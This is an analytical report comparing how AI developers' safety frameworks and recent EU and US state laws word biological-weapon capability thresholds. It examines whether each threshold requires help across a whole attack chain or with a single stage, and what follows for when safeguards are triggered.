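# Whole attack chain or single stage: how AI biological risk thresholds are worded, and what follows

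## What does a biological threshold decide, and which stages can it refer to?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, set in advance by the model's developer, at which the developer promises to assess the model further or strengthen its safeguards. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models set such thresholds for several dangers, including cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The biological thresholds concern the help a model could give to someone who wants to make and use a biological weapon. Most are a sentence or two long, and small differences in wording matter a good deal. Some are reached only if the model helps a person through an entire attack, from the first idea to mass casualties, while others can be reached if it gives enough help with one part of that process.

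Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the promise as "if-then" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: if a model exceeds a certain level, for example in biological knowledge that could help create dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decides in advance how much protection is enough because it does not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack first.

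The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compares four kinds of threshold in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A compute threshold is an amount of processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold is a number for the likelihood or severity of harm. It measures danger directly, but nobody can yet estimate that number reliably. For an outcome-based threshold, the developer starts from a threat scenario and tests how close the model would bring a malicious user to carrying it out. A capability threshold is a level of ability in the model. It is a compromise, because ability is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than compute. Developers use capability thresholds more than any other kind for biology.

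### What happens when a model crosses one

AI developers write their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies as of December 2025, nine of which use capability thresholds. Companies adopted these policies mostly voluntarily. Sixteen promised them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, but both leave developers to write the thresholds themselves.

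Crossing a threshold triggers up to three kinds of response. The most common is safeguards on use, which appear in all twelve policies. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, or restrict access to vetted users. Eleven of the twelve policies also cover security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The third response is to halt release or development. METR found conditions for halting release in nine policies and for halting development in eight.

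Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its thresholds, these responses become stricter at higher levels. A model at OpenAI's High level must have safeguards before release and security controls during development. At the next level, Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified controls that would meet the standard. Meta's policy adds an investigation. If a model appears to make possible a threat scenario that would otherwise be out of reach, Meta pauses development and checks whether other barriers remain between that scenario and a catastrophe.

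These documents change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, and a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* presents its capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, but refuses fewer questions on topics that are useful for both science and causing harm. OpenAI treats it as High for biological and chemical risk and supplies it only to approved organisations. For one of its knowledge tests, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because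 safety training may hide what the model knows. The threshold therefore depends on what the model can do, and refusals and access rules are part of how OpenAI responds to that ability. The same weights can also be at different levels for different risks. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and its first at that level for any risk.

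The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds in general as the point where potential risks warrant deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. For biology, the Forum cautions that information alone may not enable a person to meet the practical requirements, such as access to a laboratory. A developer can therefore conclude that a model has crossed a biological threshold and still believe that an attack with its help is unlikely.

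### Five stages of an attack

To ask whether a model helps with a whole attack or with part of one, a developer needs some way of dividing the attack up. This report's term for the full sequence from idea to harm is the attack chain, and for a part of it, a stage. A widely usable division comes from OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an experiment in which biologists and students attempted written research tasks, half of them with the internet alone and half with the GPT-4 model as well. (The gains from the model were mild and fell short of statistical significance.) OpenAI named five stages without publishing a definition of each. In general terms:

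- Ideation is planning, in which a person settles on an aim and judges whether it is feasible.
- Acquisition is getting hold of the materials and equipment that the plan calls for.
- Magnification is going from a small quantity to a larger one.
- Formulation is putting the material into a form suited to its intended use.
- Release is the use of the weapon against its targets.

The Frontier Model Forum divides the stages differently. Its list of abilities worth testing covers ideas, acquisition, design and formulation, and release, as well as autonomous biological research. This last item overlaps with the others, since a model that could plan and run research by itself might do the work of several stages.

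The scores in OpenAI's experiment describe five stages separately, and no participant attempted a whole chain. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one task per stage. As a sensible precaution, each task concerned a different process and a different agent, so that no participant could combine the five answers into a plan for one weapon. Within a single task, the graders did treat the steps somewhat like a chain. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because the early failure would have prevented later success.

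### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Every developer in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison qualifies the word with an adjective such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but there is no agreement on how large an uplift each adjective requires. In 2024, OpenAI used a score of 8 out of 10 on a task as its mark for increased concern, but conceded in the same publication that it did not know what level of increased access to information would be dangerous.

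Testers measure uplift against a baseline, the set of tools and information people have without the model. In OpenAI's experiment, the baseline was the internet plus whatever the participants already knew. Some developers tie it to a year. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic has used the online resources of 2023. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If the baseline is updated over time and already includes last year's models, even a very capable new model may add little to it, so absolute ability can rise for years while measured uplift stays flat. A fixed year prevents this, but the Frontier Model Forum worries that it becomes too rigid as the world around the model changes, and treats the question as open.

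Uplift also depends on who receives it. A novice here is a person with basic technical training but no specialist skill, though frameworks differ on the details. One specifies a basic relevant technical background, and another only introductory biology. An expert has advanced training in a relevant field, usually to doctoral level. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university course in biology. True novices were hard to recruit. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, and it declined to draw strong conclusions from them about students in general.

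The threat may be known, meaning that it already exists and scientists have described it, or novel, meaning that it is new or has significantly new properties. A model can raise danger by giving more people access to known threats or by making novel ones possible. Developers that have thresholds for both tend to pair novices with known threats and experts with novel ones. OpenAI's experiment covered only known threats. The company thought a model was unlikely to help create novel threats before it could speed up the search for information on existing ones.

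The remaining terms concern the gap between reading instructions and carrying them out. A wet lab is a laboratory where people physically handle biological or chemical materials. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. A bottleneck is a stage or skill whose difficulty limits success in the whole chain. In 2024, OpenAI reasoned that because bioterrorism was rare even though dangerous information was already easy to find online, the bottleneck was more likely to be something else, such as access to a wet lab or expertise in the relevant sciences. OpenAI inferred this from history, and its experiment could not test it because the experiment ended with written answers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model performs much better than the baseline at the difficult points. METR records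 that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, puts its safeguards at bottlenecks and aims to block a user's progress through those steps.

### "And" and "or"

A simple case with one novice, one baseline and one model shows how the two families of wording differ. There are two questions for each of the five stages: does the novice complete it with the baseline alone, and does the novice complete it with the model added? Each answer here is a yes or no, although real help comes in degrees.

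A whole-chain wording joins the stages with "and". The model reaches the threshold if the novice, using it, can complete ideation and acquisition and magnification and formulation and release, and could not have completed all five otherwise. A single-stage wording joins them with "or". The model reaches the threshold if it turns failure into success at ideation, or at acquisition, or at any one of the rest. Write $M_i$ for "the novice completes stage $i$ with the model" and $B_i$ for "the novice completes stage $i$ with the baseline alone", with $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not". The whole-chain condition is then

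$$(M_1 \wedge M_2 \wedge M_3 \wedge M_4 \wedge M_5) \wedge \neg(B_1 \wedge B_2 \wedge B_3 \wedge B_4 \wedge B_5)$$

and the single-stage condition is

$$(M_1 \wedge \neg B_1) \vee (M_2 \wedge \neg B_2) \vee \dots \vee (M_5 \wedge \neg B_5).$$

If the novice could not finish the chain before and can now, the model must have made the difference in at least one stage. But a model can make the difference in one stage without enabling the novice to finish the chain. With the same person, baseline and standard of success, a developer whose threshold joins the stages with "or" will therefore act no later than one that uses "and".

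The choice between "and" and "or" also changes what a tester has to show. Under "and", the tester can rule the threshold out by finding one stage that the novice still cannot complete with the model, but showing that the model has reached it takes success at all five. Under "or", success at one stage is enough to show that the model has reached the threshold, and ruling it out takes evidence that the novice cannot complete any of the five.

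Suppose a model is very good at one stage and no better than a search engine at the other four. The logic is the same whichever stage it is. A developer tests the model with novices, using a search engine as the baseline, and finds the following.

| | Novice with a search engine | Novice with the model |
|---|---|---|
| The one stage | Fails | Succeeds |
| The other four stages | Completes some, fails at others | Completes the same ones, fails at the same others |

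The model has reached the threshold under the single-stage wording, because the "or" requires only the top row, but not under the whole-chain wording, because the novice still cannot complete the bottom row. Two developers could therefore get identical scores on identical tests of this model, yet only the one using the single-stage wording would have to strengthen its safeguards before release.

The result depends on the person as well as the model. If the novice is replaced by someone who can already manage the other four stages and lacks only the one at which the model excels, that person can complete the whole chain with the model's help but not without it. The same model then meets both wordings.

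## Which developer thresholds name the whole chain, and which name a part of it?

The thresholds companies have published are a sentence or two of ordinary English, and none is as tidy as either formula. How much a model must do to reach one depends on where the chain ends and which words join its parts. The verb matters just as much, because helping someone do something is different from enabling them to do it.

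The texts also change quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted in August 2026 that much of its content dates back to 2023. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, but still applied its High level to GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) replaces an earlier policy with a different name.

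### Where the chain ends

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons extends as far as using the weapon. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. "Deploy" here means to use the weapon, though elsewhere in these policies deploying a model means making it available. The weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage, but Anthropic does not have to conclude that an attack would kill any particular number of people.

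The threshold in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) also extends to deployment. A model meets it if the model's instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

OpenAI's threshold ends earlier in the chain. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The threshold does not mention release, and it may or may not cover formulation, since a "threat" could be either the harmful material itself or a finished weapon. The next column of the same table does imply release, because OpenAI describes the associated risk there as more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups. An advantage of the earlier end point is that OpenAI need not judge whether a novice could carry out a release, which nobody could test directly.

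An earlier end point usually makes a threshold easier to reach, because most routes to using a weapon involve making one first. However, the slash in Anthropic's wording means that either "create" or "obtain" is enough. A model that helped someone obtain an existing weapon and then use it would meet Anthropic's wording but not OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind puts the end point at the harm itself. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described a model that significantly assists an actor with few resources in following scientific protocols, and so substantially increases that actor's ability to cause a "mass casualty event". The help could be narrow, since protocols are only part of the work, but Google measured it by its effect on the final outcome. Version 3.0, later the same year, dropped both the protocols and the mass casualty event. Under that version, a model reaches the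 main critical level if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in a set of reference scenarios, and that uplift leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. (Google also tracks a lower level.)

Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by its size, so the newer wording makes Google's threshold a matter of degree. A large enough rise in the chance of a severe attack meets it, even if the attack might have succeeded before and might still fail.

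OpenAI's Critical threshold names only part of the chain, because both routes to it end once the threat exists. A model can reach the threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by operating the necessary equipment itself and carrying out the "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a new or already regulated biological threat with no human involved. In the second route, "full" describes the engineering or synthesis, which is a large part of the chain but does not include release.

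Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons extends to release. It requires that a well-resourced team be able to use the model to accomplish "end-to-end agent design and deployment". Anthropic lists the stages as design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination, "as relevant", so not every stage has to apply in every case. The team is assumed to have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes.

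This end point dates from May 2026, when version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced the end-to-end wording. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes, and that wording went no further than development. By early 2026 the threshold concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents.

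ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic characterised this last change as a clarification. Anthropic writes in its changelog that the update revises the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". On the wording alone, the threshold has changed substantively since 2025. Under the 2025 text, a model that sped up one part of a state programme's development work could have counted as substantial uplift. It would now count only if a team could then finish everything up to deployment. The threshold has also become broader in one respect, because the team can now be any well-resourced group rather than a state programme.

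How much harm the weapon must be able to do is a separate question from where the chain ends, and companies often answer it outside the threshold sentence. Across its whole framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A footnote to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons sets the scale at consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Meta includes what it calls medium-impact weapons where the people who might use them have low or moderate skill. These definitions affect how hard the chain is to complete, even when the threshold sentence names no stages, because a weapon that could kill thousands is harder to make than one with no minimum level of harm.

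### "And", "or" and "any"

Write $C$, $O$ and $D$ for creating, obtaining and deploying a weapon. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has the form

$$(C \vee O) \wedge D.$$

A person may create the weapon or obtain it, but must also be able to use it. Replace the "and" with "or" and the condition becomes

$$C \vee O \vee D,$$

which help with creation alone would satisfy.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 comparison of biosafety thresholds restates Anthropic's "and deploy" as "or deploying". The Forum was condensing several companies' policies into one table and probably did not intend to change the meaning. But someone who relied on the industry's own summary would think Anthropic's threshold was lower than the one it published.

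Amazon's "produce and deploy" has the same structure as Anthropic's wording but omits the option of obtaining. OpenAI uses "or" three times at its Critical level. One separates the expert route from the automation route, and another, in "and/or", lets a full engineering cycle or a full synthesis cycle count on its own. Neither makes Critical a single-stage wording in the ordinary sense, because each alternative is a long piece of work. The third only lets the threat be either regulated or novel.

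The word "any" matters more in Meta's framework, which rates a model High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome. The framework names three catastrophic outcomes in chemistry and biology: known medium-impact weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill, high-impact weapons spread to highly skilled groups, or a highly skilled group develops a biological weapon with novel capabilities. Under these outcomes it lists five threat scenarios, each describing in one sentence what a group would become able to do.

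Some of Meta's published scenarios name only part of the chain. In one, a small cell gains enough scientific capability to succeed at complex workflows. In another, a well-resourced group procures a high-impact agent and scales up its production, so the scenario requires both acquisition and magnification. Neither mentions release. However, Meta writes that its scenarios try to simulate and measure "end-to-end pathways toward an outcome", and it withholds the steps in them while it works out how to balance transparency with security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a scenario that names two stages in public covers the whole chain in the version Meta tests against.

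xAI's approach does not fit either formula. As METR recorded, the company puts its safeguards at bottlenecks, so it works with individual steps from the start. But its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets the condition for release by how often the model answers restricted questions, which must be less than one time in twenty. This is a measure of how the model behaves once its safeguards are in place. A model could know a great deal about every stage and still pass, provided it refused to share what it knew.

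### "Help", "enable" and "uniquely enable"

When a threshold joins several parts with "and", "enable" requires that the person end up able to do every part, while "help" can be satisfied by a contribution to just one. For example, someone who packs a friend's boxes has helped her pack up and move house, but has not enabled her to do it unless she can manage everything else.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons uses the word "help", which can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, a model crosses the threshold only if it makes a significant difference and people with basic technical backgrounds end up able to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. On the loose reading, a large contribution to one stage is enough, because it is already significant help with the whole project. The safeguards Anthropic recommends for this threshold suggest a standard in between, since they call for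 a developer to argue that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" through use of the model or theft of its weights. By that standard, help with one stage matters to the extent that it raises the chance of the final harm. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so no named test settles which reading is right.

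OpenAI's High level combines "assist" and "enable" by requiring assistance that enables novices to create a threat. The assistance can be partial, as long as novices can do the rest. It is unclear how many novices must succeed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the wording does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them.

If a success rate of 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, were enough to cross the threshold, a trial with a few dozen participants would almost certainly miss it. Rates that low could still matter. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it explained that its threat models for weapons of this kind involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. Amazon's word "reliably" makes its threshold somewhat less vague by excluding a person who succeeds once through luck. It also makes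 the threshold harder to reach, and Amazon doesn't specify what success rate counts as reliable.

Of Meta's two upper levels, High uses the phrase "substantially contribute", which allows for other contributors, and Critical uses "uniquely enable", which requires that the scenario become possible because of this model and nothing else. But the verb alone does not determine the level. Meta also rates a model Critical if continuing to develop it, rather than deploying it, could substantially contribute to a scenario. And a model that uniquely enables a scenario once deployed is Critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment setting.

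That last condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, in which Meta describes its thresholds as an assessment of risk before mitigation. If Meta believes it can contain the danger, a model that uniquely enables an attack can presumably remain at High. Meta could then release the model only after safeguards had reduced its risk to moderate or lower. But it would avoid the stricter rule at Critical, under which even development may continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

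Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes both a bottleneck and the whole chain. The model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could then use the model to get from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number (for example, "hundreds") of world-leading specialists. The team must be able to complete the whole chain, but the model only has to supply what the specialist would have supplied.

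All these verbs imply a comparison with what people could do without the model. At the High level, OpenAI assumes unlimited access to its baseline of 2021 tools, which makes it harder to show that a model gives an advantage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. The row for known weapons in version 3.4 includes no explicit baseline.

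OpenAI and Meta also apply the comparison when they decide which dangers to cover. Both require an outcome to be "net new", meaning that without advanced AI it could not happen at that scale, at that cost or with that type of attacker. This is the second half of the whole-chain formula, which requires that the person could not have completed all the stages otherwise. Both apply it to the outcome as a whole, so a model that makes one stage easier does not meet the requirement if the attack was already feasible at the same scale and cost and with the same type of attacker.

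### OpenAI's tiers and their examples

OpenAI has published its biological threshold wording in two documents. The second, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Tier 2 reuses the wording of the High level in the first document, and Tier 3 reuses the wording of the Critical level. The second document also adds examples, some of which end at a different point in the attack chain from the threshold wording beside them.

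Tier 1 covers models that offer minimal advantage over search engines and public information, give only minor uplift, or lower barriers for experts. Its examples range from gathering public information within a field to "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters". Because such guidance is in the lowest tier, OpenAI's examples count against treating written help with a single procedure as enough for High. The placement makes sense if OpenAI thinks a person can have detailed instructions for a procedure and still be unable to create a threat, either because the instructions cover too little of the chain or because the person cannot carry them out.

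The examples for Tier 2, by contrast, describe accurate, detailed information like that gained from talking to an expert, which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, and which makes successful troubleshooting possible. None of them mentions creating anything, and a model could show each of these abilities at one stage while offering no help at the others. An assessor who went by the examples might place such a model in Tier 2, whereas one who went by the description would first want to know whether a novice could now create a threat.

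Both tiers include troubleshooting. In Tier 1 the model troubleshoots common failures without prompting, and in Tier 2 its information "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". The tiers therefore seem to differ more in the quality of the help and how hard it is to get elsewhere than in how many stages it covers.

The example given for Tier 3 is a model that autonomously executes a full pipeline of design, acquisition, production and deployment. This is a complete attack chain, which goes well beyond the engineering or synthesis cycle in the tier's description. A model that could do all this would also meet the description, but a model can reach Tier 3 without running the whole pipeline. Anyone who treats the example as the requirement will therefore set the bar too high.

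The tiers also leave a gap for experts. Tier 1 covers lowering barriers for them, and Tier 3 covers enabling them to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI does not say where it would put a model that greatly helps an expert with a known threat. Tier 1 is the nearest description, since Tier 2 concerns novices, but "lowers barriers" is a mild phrase for that much help.

### The one-stage model under each text

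The hypothetical model from the previous section enables a novice to complete only one stage they would otherwise fail, and the novice still fails at some of the others. The table lists each threshold's wording and the result for that novice.

| Threshold | What it names | Where the chain ends | What the model must do | Does the one-stage model reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Create/obtain and deploy" | Deployment | "Significantly help" | No on the strict reading; arguable on the loose one |
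| Anthropic, novel weapons | Design, validation, formulation and dissemination, "as relevant" | Deployment | Substitute for scarce experts | Not with a novice; possible with a team that lacks only that stage |
| OpenAI, High | Creation | Creation | Give assistance that enables | Only if everything the novice still fails at comes after creation |
| OpenAI, Critical | Development of a novel threat, or a full engineering and/or synthesis cycle | Creation | Enable an expert, or complete the cycle alone | Not with a novice; possible with an expert who lacks only that stage |
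| Google DeepMind, critical level (version 3.0) | Reference scenarios | Expected harm on a severe scale | Give uplift | Not through this novice; possible through other users |
| Meta, High | Any threat scenario | Depends on the scenario | "Substantially contribute" | Quite possibly |
| Meta, Critical | Any threat scenario | Depends on the scenario | "Uniquely enable" on deployment, with no adequate mitigation, or "substantially contribute" during development | Unlikely on deployment; possible during development |
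| Amazon | "Produce and deploy" | Deployment | Enable, "reliably" | No |
| xAI | Bottlenecks | None stated | Answer restricted questions | No uplift test; safeguards apply if the stage is a bottleneck |

The model most clearly falls short of Amazon's threshold. The novice cannot complete the chain, so the model has not enabled anyone to produce and deploy a weapon, reliably or otherwise. On the strict reading, the model also falls short of Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. If this novice is the only user, it does not meet Anthropic's standard about the likelihood of harm either, because someone who is bound to fail at another stage is no more likely to cause a catastrophe with the model's help than without it.

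Whether a model reaches OpenAI's High level depends on where the novice using it still fails. Suppose the model excels at only one stage, which comes before creation, and the novice still fails only at release. The model reaches High because the novice can now create the threat, which is all OpenAI requires. It falls short under the strict reading of Anthropic's threshold and under Amazon's wording. If the novice instead still fails at acquisition, they cannot create the threat either, and the model reaches none of the three thresholds. The end point in a threshold's wording therefore affects the result only when someone can create a weapon but not release it.

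Meta's High level is the most likely to catch the one-stage model, because the novice does not have to finish anything. If the stage is an important part of one scenario, there is a good case that a model that turns failure into success there contributes substantially. Whether Meta would agree depends on how it measures a substantial contribution and on the unpublished steps of its scenarios. If it assesses each scenario from end to end, it may judge the contribution less substantial when the novice is still stuck at the next step.

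None of these companies treats help with one stage as enough by itself to reach its threshold. Meta comes closest in its choice of verb, and xAI in its safeguards, which aim to block progress at individual bottlenecks without first assessing whether a user could complete the other stages. A model that is useful at one stage can still reach most of the other thresholds, but only in combination with something else, usually a person who can already do the rest.

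The two thresholds for skilled users are OpenAI's Critical level, which describes an expert developing a novel threat, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which describes a well-funded team. Both the expert and the team may already have most of the necessary skills. Anthropic's threshold has the most explicit whole-chain wording of any in the table, yet a model might reach it by being exceptionally good at one thing. Assessors could miss such a model if they test it with novices or wait until it performs well at every stage.

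## How do laws and the EU code word the same danger?

Companies write their own thresholds, but in California and the European Union they now do so under definitions of biological danger drafted by others. The EU definition names more activities than any company threshold. California's definition starts with the number of casualties, and New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same text.

### Six activities in the EU code

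The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can meet them by signing a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories agree to examine four "specified systemic risks", including the risk that a model will enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident. The definition includes help that greatly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or greatly increases their potential impact, in the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" of such weapons or materials.

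In most company thresholds, "and" joins things that a person must be able to complete. In the EU definition, it probably joins six activities, any one of which is enough. An employer who discriminates only in hiring still breaks a rule against discrimination in the hiring, training and promotion of staff. Read the same way, the EU definition covers a model that lowers the barriers only to acquisition. Requiring a model to lower the barriers to all six would give odd results, because someone who acquires a finished weapon doesn't need to design one. The chapter's glossary also favours the broader reading. It treats whatever follows "including" as a minimum, so a signatory should not leave any of the six out of its assessment.

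Signatories therefore examine each activity, but an activity does not trigger safeguards by itself. They use the list to identify risks, then write scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The required safeguards depend on risk tiers that each signatory defines for itself. These tiers must refer to capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached, but signatories do not have to set a tier for each activity. They also agree to settle doubts about the definition by considering the probability and severity of harm, which means considering the outcome of the whole chain.

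Two published documents show how much freedom the EU code leaves developers in wording their tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the third draft of the code. A model reaches its tier if the model's guidance significantly increases the chance that non-experts succeed in trying to "develop, acquire, or deploy" a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Because of the "or", success at one of the three could be enough. METR noted that the code does not prescribe this language. OpenAI, by contrast, copied the code's six activities into its description of the risk but kept a tier based on whether novices can create a known threat.

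The list still affects what signatories must explain. They must justify how their tiers ensure that each identified risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. A company whose tier covers only creation must therefore explain why help with acquisition or release is acceptable below that tier.

### California's "and" between harm and help

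California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the enacted text. The law's central term is "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, commits crimes without supervision, or escapes control.

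For weapons, the definition has the form

$$K \wedge (H_C \vee H_R),$$

where $K$ means that an incident causes harm on this scale and the developer's model materially contributes to it, $H_C$ means that the model gives expert-level help with creating the weapon, and $H_R$ means that it gives such help with releasing it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that fits this formula. The model's own part can be confined to one stage, but somebody has to be able to complete the chain, because otherwise nobody is hurt.

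Under the enacted text of SB 53, expert-level help with creating a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if there is also a risk of mass harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a policy think tank, joins the two conditions with "or" instead of "and", which would make expert-level help a catastrophic risk by itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments folded the bill's separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The minimum number of casualties also changed. An earlier analysis by the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft with the same "materially contribute" test but a minimum of more than 100 people.

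Legislators mentioned creation and release in the clause, but not acquisition. Obtaining materials is arguably part of creating a weapon, but obtaining a finished weapon is not. Helping someone only to obtain a finished weapon therefore seems to fall outside the clause, although the EU's list would cover it.

California's definition covers help to both novices and experts because legislators, unlike most companies, did not specify who receives it. They also set no baseline year. They excluded information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. This works much like a baseline of today's public sources without AI models, so a developer cannot escape the definition by pointing out that last year's chatbot gave the same answer. But the exclusion covers only information,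 and it is unclear how it applies when a model assembles scattered public facts into advice for one person's problem.

### New York, Illinois and a revoked federal order

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm". In *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarised this as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

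Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the New York act's weapons clause as covering "creation or use", where California's law has "creation or release". Use could be broader than release, but "use" is probably a paraphrase, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats the definitions in California, New York and Illinois as consistent.

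Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws, and the version the General Assembly passed also uses the phrase "creation or release". The law takes effect at the start of 2027, although the law firm Akerman dates the core requirements to the start of 2028.

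An earlier federal text came closer to a single-stage wording. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined "dual-use" models to include those that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons. Because the list uses "or", lowering the barrier to one activity could be enough. The order's reporting rules relied on a compute threshold in the meantime, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so there was little chance to see how the list would work as a trigger.

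### What "materially contribute" asks of one stage

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", but the rest of the text implies that the model does not have to be the only cause of harm. The law excludes harm that a model and other software cause together only if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. An attacker might therefore use a language model at one stage and quite different software at another, and the language model could still have contributed materially.

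The contribution must also make some real difference to the harm. A model that corrected the spelling in an attacker's notes would have contributed, but not materially. Help that got the attacker past a stage they could not otherwise complete would clearly be material, provided the attack then went ahead.

The harder case is an attacker who could have managed without the model, for example because a skilled colleague could have done the same work more slowly. The model then made a material contribution if "material" means substantial, but not if it means decisive. "Substantial" fits the words better, because people can contribute to something that would have happened anyway, and drafters could have chosen stricter wording. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the earlier RAISE bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. One bill introduced in the Illinois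 General Assembly covered a risk that a developer's conduct "will result in" mass harm through the "creation and release" of a weapon. Another Illinois bill referred to harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model.

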